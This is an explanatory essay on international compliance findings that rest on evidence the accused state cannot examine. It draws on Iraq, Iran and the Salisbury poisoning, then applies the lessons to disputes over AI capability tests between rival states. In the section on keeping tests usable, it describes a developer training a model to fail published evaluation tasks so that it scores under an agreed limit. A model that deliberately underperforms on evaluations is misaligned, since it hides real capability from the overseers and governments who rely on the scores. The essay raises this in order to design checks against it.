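# Compliance findings based on evidence the accused state cannot examine

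## What is withheld, from whom, and whose acceptance matters

A compliance finding is an official statement that a state has, or has not, kept to an agreement. Governments and international bodies issue such findings in areas such as nuclear material, chemical weapons and trade, and some rest on evidence that the accused state is not allowed to examine. For example, an intelligence service may have supplied documents that would expose its source if shared. The accused state learns what rule it is said to have broken, and perhaps what it must do to comply, but it can't check the proof. An innocent state therefore can't point to the mistake, while a guilty one can easily dismiss the finding by objecting to the secrecy. In the best-known case, Iran rejected as forgeries the documents on nuclear weapons work that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) presented to it. A similar dispute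 could follow if a government announced, based on secret tests, that a rival's AI model had crossed an agreed limit.

### Findings, claims and judgments

The body that makes a finding (the issuing body) may be a single government, an international agency, or a board on which governments vote. The US State Department publishes a yearly report on whether other countries keep their arms control commitments. At the IAEA, inspectors report and a board of 35 member states decides. In many findings, the issuing body doesn't allege a breach but says only that it can't confirm that the accused has complied.

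An intelligence claim is about facts, for example that a state has dug a new tunnel or that one of its laboratories has ordered an odd quantity of some chemical. Such a claim can be true and alarming even if the state has broken no promise. A compliance finding applies a rule to the facts. The issuing body has to name the promise and explain why the conduct breaks it, and because the finding is official, that body must answer for it if the facts turn out to be wrong.

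A court judgment also applies a rule to facts. It differs from a compliance finding mostly in who decides and how. Judges are supposed to have no stake in the outcome, both sides get to address them, and rules settled beforehand govern what counts as evidence. Most compliance findings lack at least one of these features. When the State Department accuses a rival, it also judges the accusation, and the rival gets no hearing. Members of the IAEA board hear the accused, but they vote as governments, with alliances and oil contracts to consider. World Trade Organization dispute panels are much closer to courts and take written submissions from both parties.

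Withheld evidence causes so much trouble here because a compliance finding often relies on intelligence but has consequences closer to those of a criminal conviction, including sanctions, loss of trade and occasionally the threat of force. Intelligence services are rarely expected to publish their sources, but few people would expect a defendant to accept a conviction based on papers that nobody has let him read.

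### Degrees of withholding

From here on, "withheld evidence" means material the finding relies on that the accused state may not see, or may not copy and have checked. The term covers quite different situations.

In the most extreme case, the accused knows the charge, or perhaps only the treaty article it allegedly violated, but not what the evidence is. It can deny the charge or defend its conduct in general terms, but it has to guess what to rebut. Suppose the evidence is a photograph of drums leaving a warehouse at night, and the drums held paint. The accused could quickly clear this up with shipping records, but it doesn't know to produce them because nobody mentioned the warehouse.

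The issuing body can instead give the accused a gist, which is a summary of the secret evidence detailed enough to answer. "Workers moved drums out of this warehouse on the night of 3 March" is a gist, because the accused can look for the shipping records. "Suspicious movements at several sites" is too vague to answer. Even with a good gist, the accused cannot check whether the underlying evidence, such as a photograph, shows what the summary claims, or whether it exists.

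A further step is to show the evidence without handing it over. Officials of the accused state read the papers in a room, under supervision, and give them back. They can catch a misspelt name, a wrong letterhead, or a meeting dated to a public holiday, but they can't examine the file for signs of tampering or take a drawing home to an engineer who would see that the machine in it could never work. Their ability to contest the evidence therefore depends heavily on whom they bring.

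Finally, the issuing body can give the accused all the evidence and keep it from the public. The accused can then check it thoroughly, but outsiders hear two governments give opposite accounts of documents they can't read. Sometimes the accused wants the evidence kept secret because it concerns the state's military sites or its companies' trade secrets.

An issuing body can choose different levels of disclosure for different audiences. It may brief its allies in detail, give the accused a gist and tell the press almost nothing. Partial disclosure means releasing only some of the evidence, or releasing all of it to only some people. So one usually has to ask from whom the evidence is withheld, as well as how much of it is secret.

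### Three audiences

For the accused state, accepting a finding means remedying the breach or cooperating with further investigation. Most issuing bodies would count it as a success if a government closed a suspect plant and let inspectors in while still denying everything. In many disputes the accused already knows whether the finding is true. A government that has built a secret enrichment plant would learn from the evidence only how much the other side knows, which is one reason the other side is reluctant to show it. Disclosure to the accused is still useful because it lets an innocent state correct an error and deprives a guilty state of the complaint that nobody would show it the evidence.

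Third states are the governments that are neither accuser nor accused but must vote, apply sanctions or take a side. Unlike the accused, they have no way of finding out at home whether the finding is true. Accepting it has consequences for them, such as lost contracts for their companies or a neighbour taking offence. They don't need certainty, but they need enough confidence to justify those consequences and an explanation they can give their own parliaments. They will also ask what the accuser stands to gain.

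Publics accept a finding when they support or at least tolerate the response to it. These publics include voters in the issuing state and in third states, who may pay more for fuel or goods because of sanctions, and people in the accused state, whose anger can make it harder for their government to back down.

A disclosure that helps with one audience can be useless or harmful with another. Sharing evidence confidentially with the accused state gives it a fair chance to reply but leaves the public unable to judge the finding. A press conference with photographs may win support from voters and third states but make it harder for the accused to comply quietly. An issuing body may decide that it does not need the accused's agreement if enough third states are willing to act.

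### What a test of an AI model measures

In a dispute about AI, the evidence would mostly be results from capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do. For each task in a typical cyber evaluation, the tester sets up a computer system with a deliberate weakness and hides a short string of text inside it. The model solves the task if it breaks in and reports the string, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

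A held-out test uses tasks that the tester keeps unpublished, so that no developer can have trained a model on them. A model trained on the solutions can repeat them without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. Secrecy therefore has a purpose here besides protecting sources, because a tester who publishes the tasks to prove the verdict may spoil the test for the next model.

The score also depends on the tester's elicitation, which is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. Much of that effort goes into the scaffold, or harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. A bare model can only write an answer, but a scaffold lets it run a command, read the error message, try something else and keep notes on what failed. Two competent and honest testers with different scaffolds can get quite different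 scores from the same model.

If an agreement limits what a model *can* do, a high score is stronger evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester didn't try hard enough. A high score isn't proof either, because the tasks may have been too easy, the solutions may have leaked, or the scaffold may have done part of the work credited to the model.

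### Where the United States and China stand

No treaty limits what an AI model may be capable of. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Even without a treaty, the US Commerce Department's testing centre has already published evaluations of Chinese models.

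In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the policy researchers Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US centre behind such findings at only $15 million, against almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. They found no equivalent centre in China, where several ministries and agencies share oversight. Many of the most experienced Chinese specialists work in private research institutes, which have no authority to demand access to a company's most advanced models. If Washington announced that a Chinese model had exceeded some limit, it isn't obvious which Chinese body would test the model in response.

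China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks a "super intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and its fact sheet does not define "incident", as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned at the time that dialogue must not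 "drift toward global governance".

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sharing methods would fall well short of accepting each other's results, but two governments that had compared their methods would have less room to disagree about what a score means.

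The Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November added little to this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention testing. Trump supported at least minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on iDNES.cz. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump, who had resisted regulation, changed course and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details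 of their content or timing.

The same day, Bessent described something firmer, an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This was the closest the meeting came to producing a rule. But no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government that wanted to accuse the other of breaking the understanding would therefore have no clause to cite. Neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

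### An invented case

There is no real finding of this kind to study, so this example is invented. Suppose two rival states, A and B, have agreed that no model may solve more than 50% of cyber tasks of a certain type. State A's testing institute runs 120 held-out tasks of that type on a model from state B. The model solves 68, or 56.7%. The limit is 60 tasks, so A announces that B's model is over it by eight.

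B objects. Its engineers tested the same model on 120 tasks of the same type, using their own scaffold, and the model solved 49 (40.8%), eleven tasks under the limit. Neither side has seen the other's tasks.

The two results differ by 19 tasks, or nearly 16 percentage points, and several things could explain the gap. A's tasks may be easier than B's, though both fit the agreed description. A may have built a better scaffold. B may have built a poor one on purpose, since B benefits from a low score and A from a high one. A may have made a scoring mistake or accidentally included a hint in the instructions. Some of the gap may be luck. Several of these explanations could hold even if both sides reported honestly.

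B can't tell which explanation is right without seeing more of A's test. A could give B a gist covering the kinds of systems attacked, the tools the model had, and the number of tasks it solved in each category. It could let B's engineers read the tasks and the records of the model's attempts in a supervised room. Or it could give B everything and publish only the score. But A faces the same problem, because B's 49% also rests on tasks and software that A can't inspect. Third states see two percentages, each from a government with an interest in the answer.

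A state accused of hiding a uranium plant normally knows whether it built one. B's government may not know how well its model performs under a scaffold that its own engineers never tried, so it may sincerely deny the accusation and be wrong. In that case, B would have reason to want A's evidence both to dispute the accusation and to learn something about its own model.

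## Deciding what has to stay secret

State A says that a model from state B solved 68 of 120 secret tasks, eight over the agreed limit, and now has to decide how much of the test to show. It might withhold evidence for any of three reasons. Releasing evidence can expose the person or device that supplied it. The evidence can itself be dangerous, like a recipe for a nerve agent. Test tasks also stop being useful once developers have seen them.

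Who can safely see the evidence depends on why it is secret, a difference officials tend to blur by calling all of it "sensitive". An informant's report endangers him mainly if it reaches the state he informs on. A nerve agent recipe is most dangerous in the hands of people who can't already make one, so the accused may be the only reader who learns nothing from it. Test tasks do the most damage if they reach the company whose next model A will want to test. A government with no AI industry could read all of them without spoiling the tests, provided it kept them to itself.

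### Protecting a source

Usually the details around a fact, rather than the fact itself, expose the source. A photograph shows where the camera was, and a quoted remark narrows the suspects to the people who were in the room. The issuing body can often publish a gist that leaves out those details but keeps the fact, or a commercial satellite picture that shows the same fact. It can also wait to publish, since an informant who has left the country needs less protection than one still in his job.

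Outsiders can rarely check a state's claim that it must keep evidence secret to protect a source. Confirming that the source exists and is at risk requires learning who the source is, so the check is left to people inside the accusing state, such as a judge with a security clearance or a legislature's intelligence committee, or to a close ally's intelligence service. That makes source protection the easiest reason to abuse. An intelligence service can use it to hide that three reports all came from one man, or that nobody had examined the documents carefully, as with the forged letters about uranium from Niger that the United States used against Iraq.

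Accusers also use source protection to hide a tactical motive. In December 2002 an Iraqi presidential adviser demanded that Washington produce its evidence at once. Richard Spertzel, a former weapons inspector, answered that intelligence agencies had to be careful, because Iraq's line had always been "Show us everything you have, and I'm sure we can explain it all away", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report*. An accused state that knows exactly what evidence the accuser holds can indeed invent a story to match it. But that risk only justifies delaying disclosure, and nobody's safety depends on it. The accuser can ask the accused to commit to an account before showing it the evidence.

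### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

A claim that evidence is hazardous is easier to test, because a specialist can check it by reading the evidence. But it is hard to find a specialist whom everyone will allow to read it and whose judgment they will all accept.

In November 2002 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons programmes. The Council has five permanent members with vetoes (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) and ten members elected by the General Assembly for two years. On 7 December Iraq handed over 11,807 pages, 352 pages of supplements and a stack of computer disks, by the Los Angeles Times' count. Iraq, the accused state, had written this evidence itself, and the governments that couldn't read all of it were third states that would soon have to say whether Iraq had told the truth.

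The day before, the Council had agreed, in a statement the United Nations released, that UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, would keep the declaration and, with the IAEA, screen it for anything that could help others build weapons. Two days later the Council's president, the Colombian ambassador Alfonso Valdivieso, instead gave immediate access to "those members with the expertise to assess the risks of proliferation" (United Nations, *Press Statement on Iraq by Security Council President*, 2002), which in practice meant the five permanent members. According to Preston's (2002) report in the New York Times, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, did not want to wait the seven to ten days that screening would have taken. Powell, who had just announced a large increase in military aid to Colombia,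 spoke to Colombian officials over the weekend. A Colombian diplomat admitted that his government had made a "political decision". American diplomats then sent the document to Washington and made copies for the other four permanent members.

The American argument was that all five permanent members of the Security Council already had nuclear weapons and would learn nothing from Iraq's attempts to build one. This is a sound argument about nuclear risk. It depends on what a state already knows, not on whether it is trusted. Russia received the full text although, as the Los Angeles Times reported, many believed it had helped Baghdad outwit earlier inspectors. The argument is weaker for the chemical and biological parts, because having nuclear weapons doesn't mean a state already knows how to make chemical or biological ones.

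The Security Council's elected members received an edited version of Iraq's declaration. UNMOVIC edited the chemical and biological portion and the IAEA the nuclear one, according to UN News' *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration prepared for all Security Council members* (2002). The IAEA told the Council, and repeated in its *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*, that it had removed weapons technology, descriptions of Iraq's attempts to develop it or to produce fissile material, and anything that would serve as a "shopping list" of equipment or a guide to buying it. The IAEA called this editing minimal. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the elected members received only about 3,500 of some 12,000 pages. Both statements may be true, because the IAEA was speaking only of the nuclear part, some 2,100 pages.

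Most of the ten accepted this, Mexico without enthusiasm. Norway and Syria complained, according to PBS (2002). Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, called Washington's handling of the document "unfortunate", as MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* (2002) reported. Syria sent its copy back the next day and asked for the full text. When the Council met to discuss the declaration, Syria's ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, attended but did not take part, saying he could not evaluate a text he had not seen in full, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002).

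Wehbe had good reason to object. At that meeting the American ambassador accused Iraq of concealing things by leaving them out of the declaration. Nobody can check such a charge against an edited copy, because a missing passage may be one that Iraq never wrote or one that the editors removed. For example, the IAEA found that the nuclear volume on the years after 1991 did not mention Iraq's failed attempts to import aluminium tubes, but it understood that Iraq had covered them in the part on missiles. An elected member could not check either point and had to rely on the IAEA.

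There were still some checks on the editors. The IAEA had received its own copy of the nuclear volumes in Vienna, so Washington couldn't have altered those without the inspectors noticing. Iraq itself had warned the Council that publishing the details on making weapons would be dangerous, and third states have fairly good reason to believe in a hazard that accuser and accused agree on. They had less reason to accept the removal of suppliers' names. A list of companies that sold Iraq its equipment would help the next buyer, but it would also embarrass the companies and their governments. Jonathan Tucker, another former inspector, told the Los Angeles Times that firms had helped earlier inspectors on condition that nobody named them in public. Safety and commercial discretion were both reasons to remove the names, and a reader of the edited version couldn't tell which had prompted the cut.

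### A weapons document under seal

The permanent members also had a legal argument. Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in the text on the site of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, nuclear-weapon states promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" states without such weapons to make them. The article does not mention documents, but it would be hard to argue that giving a state a usable bomb design is not assistance. The five could still share Iraq's papers among themselves, because the ban on assistance covers only help to states without nuclear weapons. Article I also does not justify withholding a whole weapons file, because dates, letterheads, names and budgets do not show anyone how to build a bomb. An accused state often needs those details to show that a document is false.

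The rule has an odd result for drawings and calculations. Showing the accused state a design that really came from its own laboratories tells it nothing new, but a good forgery may give it the first working design it has seen. The accuser can therefore be sure that the release is safe only if the finding is true, which is the point in dispute.

A document that Iran showed the IAEA was a simpler case, because nobody doubted that it was genuine. The IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2005) that it contained instructions for turning uranium gas into metal and casting the metal into hemispheres, a shape used in the core of a bomb. Iran said the black-market network that sold it centrifuge drawings had included the document without being asked. The document was 15 pages long and gave no dimensions for finished parts, according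 to the IAEA (2006). Iran refused to give the IAEA a copy, but in January 2006 it let inspectors read the document again and put it under IAEA seal.

A seal of this kind shows whether anyone has opened the container. Inspectors could return to the same 15 pages whenever they wanted, as Porter (2008) noted in *Did IAEA Revive Uranium Paper Issue Under Pressure?*, and Iran could not swap or shorten them unnoticed. No additional copy of the instructions had to be sent anywhere. Iran nevertheless handed over a copy in November 2007. The IAEA then shared it with Pakistan, where it appeared to have originated, as the agency reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). Pakistan had its own nuclear weapons and was unlikely to learn much from the paper, but it could provide information about the paper's origin. By May 2008 the IAEA had confirmed that an identical document existed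 in Pakistan.

The secrecy did little harm here because the parties were arguing about how Iran had obtained the document and hardly at all about its contents. Porter, a journalist critical of US policy, argued that Iran had not asked for it, that the IAEA had accepted this in November 2007, and that the agency revived the matter in 2008 under American pressure. His evidence that the IAEA had accepted Iran's account is poor. The sentence he quoted from the 2007 report is about how Iran acquired its centrifuges, and the IAEA wrote in the same report that it was still seeking information from Pakistan about the uranium document. But anyone could follow the dispute and take a side without reading the instructions in the document.

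### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. It also put a police officer, Nicholas Bailey, in hospital. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of agents that Soviet chemists developed, and accused Russia. Russia denied it and asked for samples, which Britain refused to give. Britain instead asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, to identify the substance independently.

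The OPCW's experts took their own blood samples from the three patients and environmental samples from contaminated places. A British expert was present when they divided the samples, and Britain kept one portion of each, according to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). Two laboratories analysed the environmental samples and another two analysed the blood. The OPCW told no member state which laboratories it had chosen. It also obtained portions of the samples the British authorities had taken, to check Britain's analysis.

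On 4 April Russia, with China and Iran, proposed to the OPCW's Executive Council that Britain and Russia investigate jointly. Britain's delegation called the idea perverse. Russia complained, correctly, that the accuser held portions of the evidence and the accused held none. Britain answered that a suspect does not get to join the investigation. Six members voted for the proposal, 15 voted against and 17 abstained. The abstentions suggest that many third states did not want to choose between those arguments before they had seen a result.

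The OPCW released its results on 12 April in two versions. The public version, the page-and-a-half *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and described it as highly pure, but did not name it. The name and structure were in a classified report available to every member state, including Russia. The director-general had told the Council that other members' access depended on British consent, so the rules allowed Britain, the accuser, to withhold the full report from Russia, the accused. According to the OPCW, Britain asked for the full report to go to all members and for the summary to be made public.

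Russia did not accept the result. Two days later its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory working for the OPCW had found traces of BZ, a different chemical that he linked to NATO armies. *Novichok between opinion and fact* (Arms Control Law, 2018) describes the Council's discussion of the classified report on 18 April, where the director-general explained that the OPCW's own laboratory had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample, a sample of known content used to check analysts' work. The public could not check either man's claim, because both were describing documents it could not read. A statement in Russia's defence, circulated by the United Nations (2018), accused Britain of forbidding the experts to name the chemical or to mention what help Britain had asked for. The public summary did not name the chemical, but the rest of the accusation is weak, because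 the director-general had told the Council eight days before the summary appeared that Britain wanted the substance identified.

Even full agreement on the chemical would not have settled whether Russia had used it, because Britain's case for that rested on other evidence. Samples would have let Russia check the OPCW's identification, but they might not have shown where the poison was made. When the same chemical poisoned two more people nearby that summer, the OPCW (2018) could not tell from the impurities whether both lots came from the same batch.

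In November 2019, member states decided to add the Novichok agents to the treaty's published list of controlled chemicals, which has to describe what it covers. So what the OPCW had kept from the public in April 2018 was, at least in outline, considered safe enough to publish 19 months later. The secrecy did not limit Russia's ability to answer, because Russia had the full report. It did limit the public, which had only the short summary to weigh against Lavrov's claim.

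The two treaties also explain why access to the evidence was much wider in the Salisbury case than in the Iraqi case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into states with nuclear weapons and states without, and the Council's permanent members could use that division to decide who read what. All members of the chemical weapons treaty have given up the same weapons, so there was no comparable group to favour. An agreement on AI would have to choose one of these approaches, and it would be better to choose before the first accusation.

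### What AI test tasks can teach

Many AI test tasks are harmless to read. If the tester has planted a weakness in a practice system, an attacker learns little from the task, since no real system has that particular weakness. An attacker could learn more from a task that uses a real, unrepaired flaw in software that people rely on. Tasks on pathogens can be more dangerous to disclose. A question that asks a model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure may reveal little, but the marking guide contains the correction.

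The records of what the model did need the same care. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, the record of its attempt is both a worked solution and the best proof that the model can do the task. The uranium document did not have this problem, because the dispute was about how Iran got it. But if B says that A's tasks were too easy or that A marked them wrongly, B has to see the content to make its case.

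Letting B's own specialists read the tasks often creates little hazard, because a state with a strong cyber agency already knows most of the techniques. The exception is a flaw B doesn't know about, which it could use against A's computers. A could also abuse the hazard argument by labeling all 120 tasks hazardous when only ten contain anything dangerous. To guard against that, the agreement could require A to state how many tasks it is withholding as hazardous and of what type, and could give the sorting to someone other than the testers, much as the Council left the editing to inspectors in 2002.

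### Keeping the test usable

The only reason to keep the remaining 110 tasks secret would be that the next model could learn published solutions in training. In a dispute about a limit, that can distort the score in either direction.

Suppose A publishes 30 of the 120 tasks, and B's next model can really solve 40% of tasks of this type, which is under the limit of 50%, or 60 tasks. If the model learned the solutions to the 30 published tasks in training, it will solve all of those and about 36 of the other 90, for a total of 66. A will then announce a breach that has not happened. A developer could also hide a real breach. A model able to solve 60% of the tasks would normally score about 72, but if the developer trained it to fail the 30 published ones, it would score about 54, which is under the limit.

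A can avoid both errors by writing 30 new tasks of equal difficulty, so the argument for secrecy is partly about cost. That cost is real for a body with as small a budget as the US testing centre's, but money can solve it, and it is a different kind of reason from protecting an informant's life.

Anyone with access to a few models can check whether a test has leaked by giving a model the old tasks and some fresh ones of the same type. If it does far better on the old ones, it has probably seen them. If it does equally well on both, the old tasks are still usable. The usual abuse of secrecy is to withhold a test indefinitely to hide bad tasks. Another is for the accusing state, A, to withhold the test from the accused state, B, while A's own companies get to see it. B would want to know who in A's industry had helped write the tasks.

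### Redaction, substitutes and retired tests

A can release part of its evidence in several ways. One is to redact it, publishing the instructions for each task without the attack code or the marking guide. B could then check whether an instruction accidentally contained a hint, but not whether A had marked the answers correctly. The Iraqi case suggests that the editor should mark each cut where it falls and give its length, so that readers can tell whether a passage was removed or never existed.

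A harmless substitute task calls for the same skills on a safe object. The tester replaces a dangerous virus with a harmless relative that needs the same laboratory steps, or an unrepaired flaw in a real program with a similar flaw in a program written for the test. B may object that success on safe tasks proves nothing about dangerous ones. The two states can settle that in advance by checking whether several models' scores on both kinds of task rise and fall together. Someone still has to hold the dangerous tasks and run them at least once. Substitutes also leak into training data like any other task, so they address the hazard but not the problem of reuse.

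A could instead release part of the test straight away, drawing 30 of the 120 tasks by lot in B's presence and handing them over with the full records of the model's attempts. If A had wrongly counted eight successes, correcting them would lower the score from 68 to the limit of 60. A random 30 tasks would include at least one of those eight about 91% of the time. A single mistake would not overturn the finding, but it would give B a strong case for seeing more. Cryptographic methods can prove some things about unpublished tasks, but B learns more from reading real ones.

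The last option is to publish the whole test after A has replaced it. This comes too late for the finding in dispute, since B may face sanctions long before then. But it gives testers a reason to be careful, because they know that B's engineers will eventually read every task. The agreement should set the publication date beforehand, or A will be tempted to publish only the tests that make it look good. This approach suits tasks based on software flaws, because most of the danger passes once the maker has fixed the program and users have installed the fix. Tasks that reveal how to make a pathogen more dangerous would never become safe to publish.

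## Checking evidence supplied by an interested government

An issuing body has to decide whether to believe the evidence before it decides how much of it to show. A state that runs its own tests, like A in the invented case, at least knows how it got the results. An international agency often depends on material from a government that wants the accused found in violation. That government may be honest, but it has little reason to look hard for mistakes in material that supports its case.

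The agency can check such material in four ways. It can ask where the material came from and who has handled it since, because anyone along the way could have altered it. It can look for contradictions within the material, such as a signature by someone who had already left the job. It can look for another source that agrees, and make sure that this source didn't get its information from the same place. And it can work out what an inspector would find if the claim were true, and send one to look. Inspection usually costs the most, but it is the hardest check to defeat by forgery, because even a careful forger can't put uranium in a warehouse.

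### The letters from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger, a uranium producer in West Africa, had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. In September 2002 Britain published a claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Two weeks later an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of papers that seemed to document the sale. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for the papers, which should have raised doubts about them from the start.

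The US Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau suspected the Niger papers as soon as he saw them. The stamp of Niger's embassy looked odd to him, and it also appeared on a companion paper about a joint military campaign against the major powers by Iraq and Iran, which were old enemies. CIA analysts didn't ask for copies because they believed the foreign intelligence service had already given them the text word for word. The CIA received a set anyway, but it stayed in a vault. In December 2002 the State Department publicly accused Iraq of leaving its "efforts to procure uranium from Niger" out of its declaration to the Security Council.

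On 6 January 2003 Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq team, asked the United States for details of the purported uranium deal between Iraq and Niger. Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* describes months of pleading. The chronology attached to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal* gives a date only for the January request but notes that Baute had asked for information before. Baute received the papers on 4 February, 29 days after that request and almost four months after the US embassy in Rome got them.

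Baute's team took only a few hours to see that the documents were fake, according to Prospect. One letter, dated 10 October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Its letterhead was that of a 1980s military government, and the president's signature on another letter looked "childlike", sources told CNN (2003). A reporter who covered the story for Reuters recalled in BusinessLIVE (2023) that Baute had settled the matter with a few Google searches.

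The IAEA still took until 3 March to give Washington its conclusion. First it compared the letters with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, interviewed Iraqi officials and consulted outside experts. The Iraqi diplomat al-Zahawie told Time that inspectors had asked him about a letter with both a seal and a signature, although official Iraqi letters normally carried one or the other. They took a copy of his signature to compare. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic", as the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* records. Four days later the CIA accepted that conclusion in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei spoke.

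### Several governments, one set of papers

In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France, too, believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. This looked like independent support until 4 March 2003, when the Americans learned that France had relied on the same papers. Britain said it had corroborating evidence of its own, but the CIA chronology indicates that Britain didn't share it with the CIA. A diplomatic source close to the IAEA told The Independent that the agency had received nothing from Britain either (*Nuclear watchdog denies Blair's claim of 'separate intelligence'*). Britain may have had good evidence, but a second source that nobody else can examine adds only the word of the government citing it.

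President George W. Bush nevertheless cited Britain for the uranium claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January. A CIA official and a White House official had agreed on this beforehand. Both told the Senate committee that they had discussed how to avoid exposing a classified source, but never whether the claim was credible. In effect, the need for secrecy led them to cite an ally instead of checking the claim.

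American officials also missed a chance to inspect. In November 2002 a US Navy report claimed that uranium from Niger, bound for Iraq, was in a warehouse in Benin. The report gave the name and telephone numbers of a businessman willing to talk, but nobody called him. An American officer visited in December and saw what looked like bales of cotton, but he had no radiation detector, and his report didn't come out until February. The Pentagon's intelligence agency was still citing the warehouse claim in June 2003.

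Secrecy doesn't explain all of this, since the CIA could have read the letters in October and chose not to. But the State Department analyst's doubts stayed in internal e-mails while his own department repeated the accusation in public. The letters lost their credibility only when a body outside the governments relying on them could read copies and publish its conclusion. Because the letters were crude, a forger who had checked the foreign minister's name might have escaped detection by Baute's searches. An outside check that finds nothing wrong is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds a mistake.

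### The aluminium tubes and the February presentation

The tubes were a different problem, because nobody disputed that they existed. Iraq ordered 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes in 2000, and a shipment was intercepted in Jordan in 2001. The US government believed they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iraq said they were for 81-millimetre rockets. The main clue was the tolerance, meaning how far each tube could depart from its specified size. Iraq had demanded more precision than American officials thought a simple rocket needed.

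The tubes' origin did not establish their purpose. The IAEA reviewed Iraq's design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and interviewed the people involved. It found that Iraqi engineers had taken the original tolerances from a few imported rockets before 1987, and that successive committees had changed them as the copies kept failing. It concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. After the invasion, American-led investigators also judged rockets the best explanation. But ElBaradei had told the Council that Iraq's attempts to buy the tubes broke the sanctions on it. It would therefore have been correct to find that Iraq had violated import controls, but not that the tubes showed a revived bomb programme.

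Colin Powell included the tubes when he presented the American case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, the day after Baute received the Niger letters. Powell had refused to use anything that intelligence analysts didn't support, and the CIA had cut some claims that came from a single uncorroborated source, according to the Senate committee. He did not mention the uranium claim. But his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories relied mainly on an Iraqi defector in Germany whom CIA officers had not been able to question, and who later admitted making it up. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council on 7 March that his teams had found no evidence of such laboratories, according to the United Nations (2003).

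Powell also played recordings of intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs. Other governments could hear and see this evidence, but they couldn't test the originals. One complaint in Iraq's reply, carried by ReliefWeb, was that Powell had misquoted Blix by leaving out a comparison with South Africa. This was easier to judge because Blix's statement was public, so anyone could read it and decide whether the omission mattered.

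### Most secret material is not forged

Defenders of secret evidence can fairly argue that the Niger letters were unusual. Powell reminded the Council on 7 March that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme, and then discovered that it had one. An agency that refuses intelligence can therefore miss a real breach. In its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the IAEA told its board that some information from third parties had lacked credibility and some had proved accurate, but it gave no numbers for either.

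A government's refusal to show its evidence is only a weak sign of forgery. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 of every 100 secret items are genuine, and that governments let outsiders examine 60% of the genuine items but only 20% of the false ones. Outsiders would never see 38 genuine items and 4 false ones, so about one in ten of the unexamined items would be false, compared with one in twenty overall. Any single unexamined item would still probably be genuine. But if a finding depended on five unexamined items, and their faults were unrelated, the chance that all five were genuine would be only about 61%.

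The argument that most material is genuine also fails to account for the more common danger of misreading it. The tubes and the orders for them were real, so checking their authenticity would have given the American interpretation more support than it deserved.

### Intelligence in IAEA conclusions

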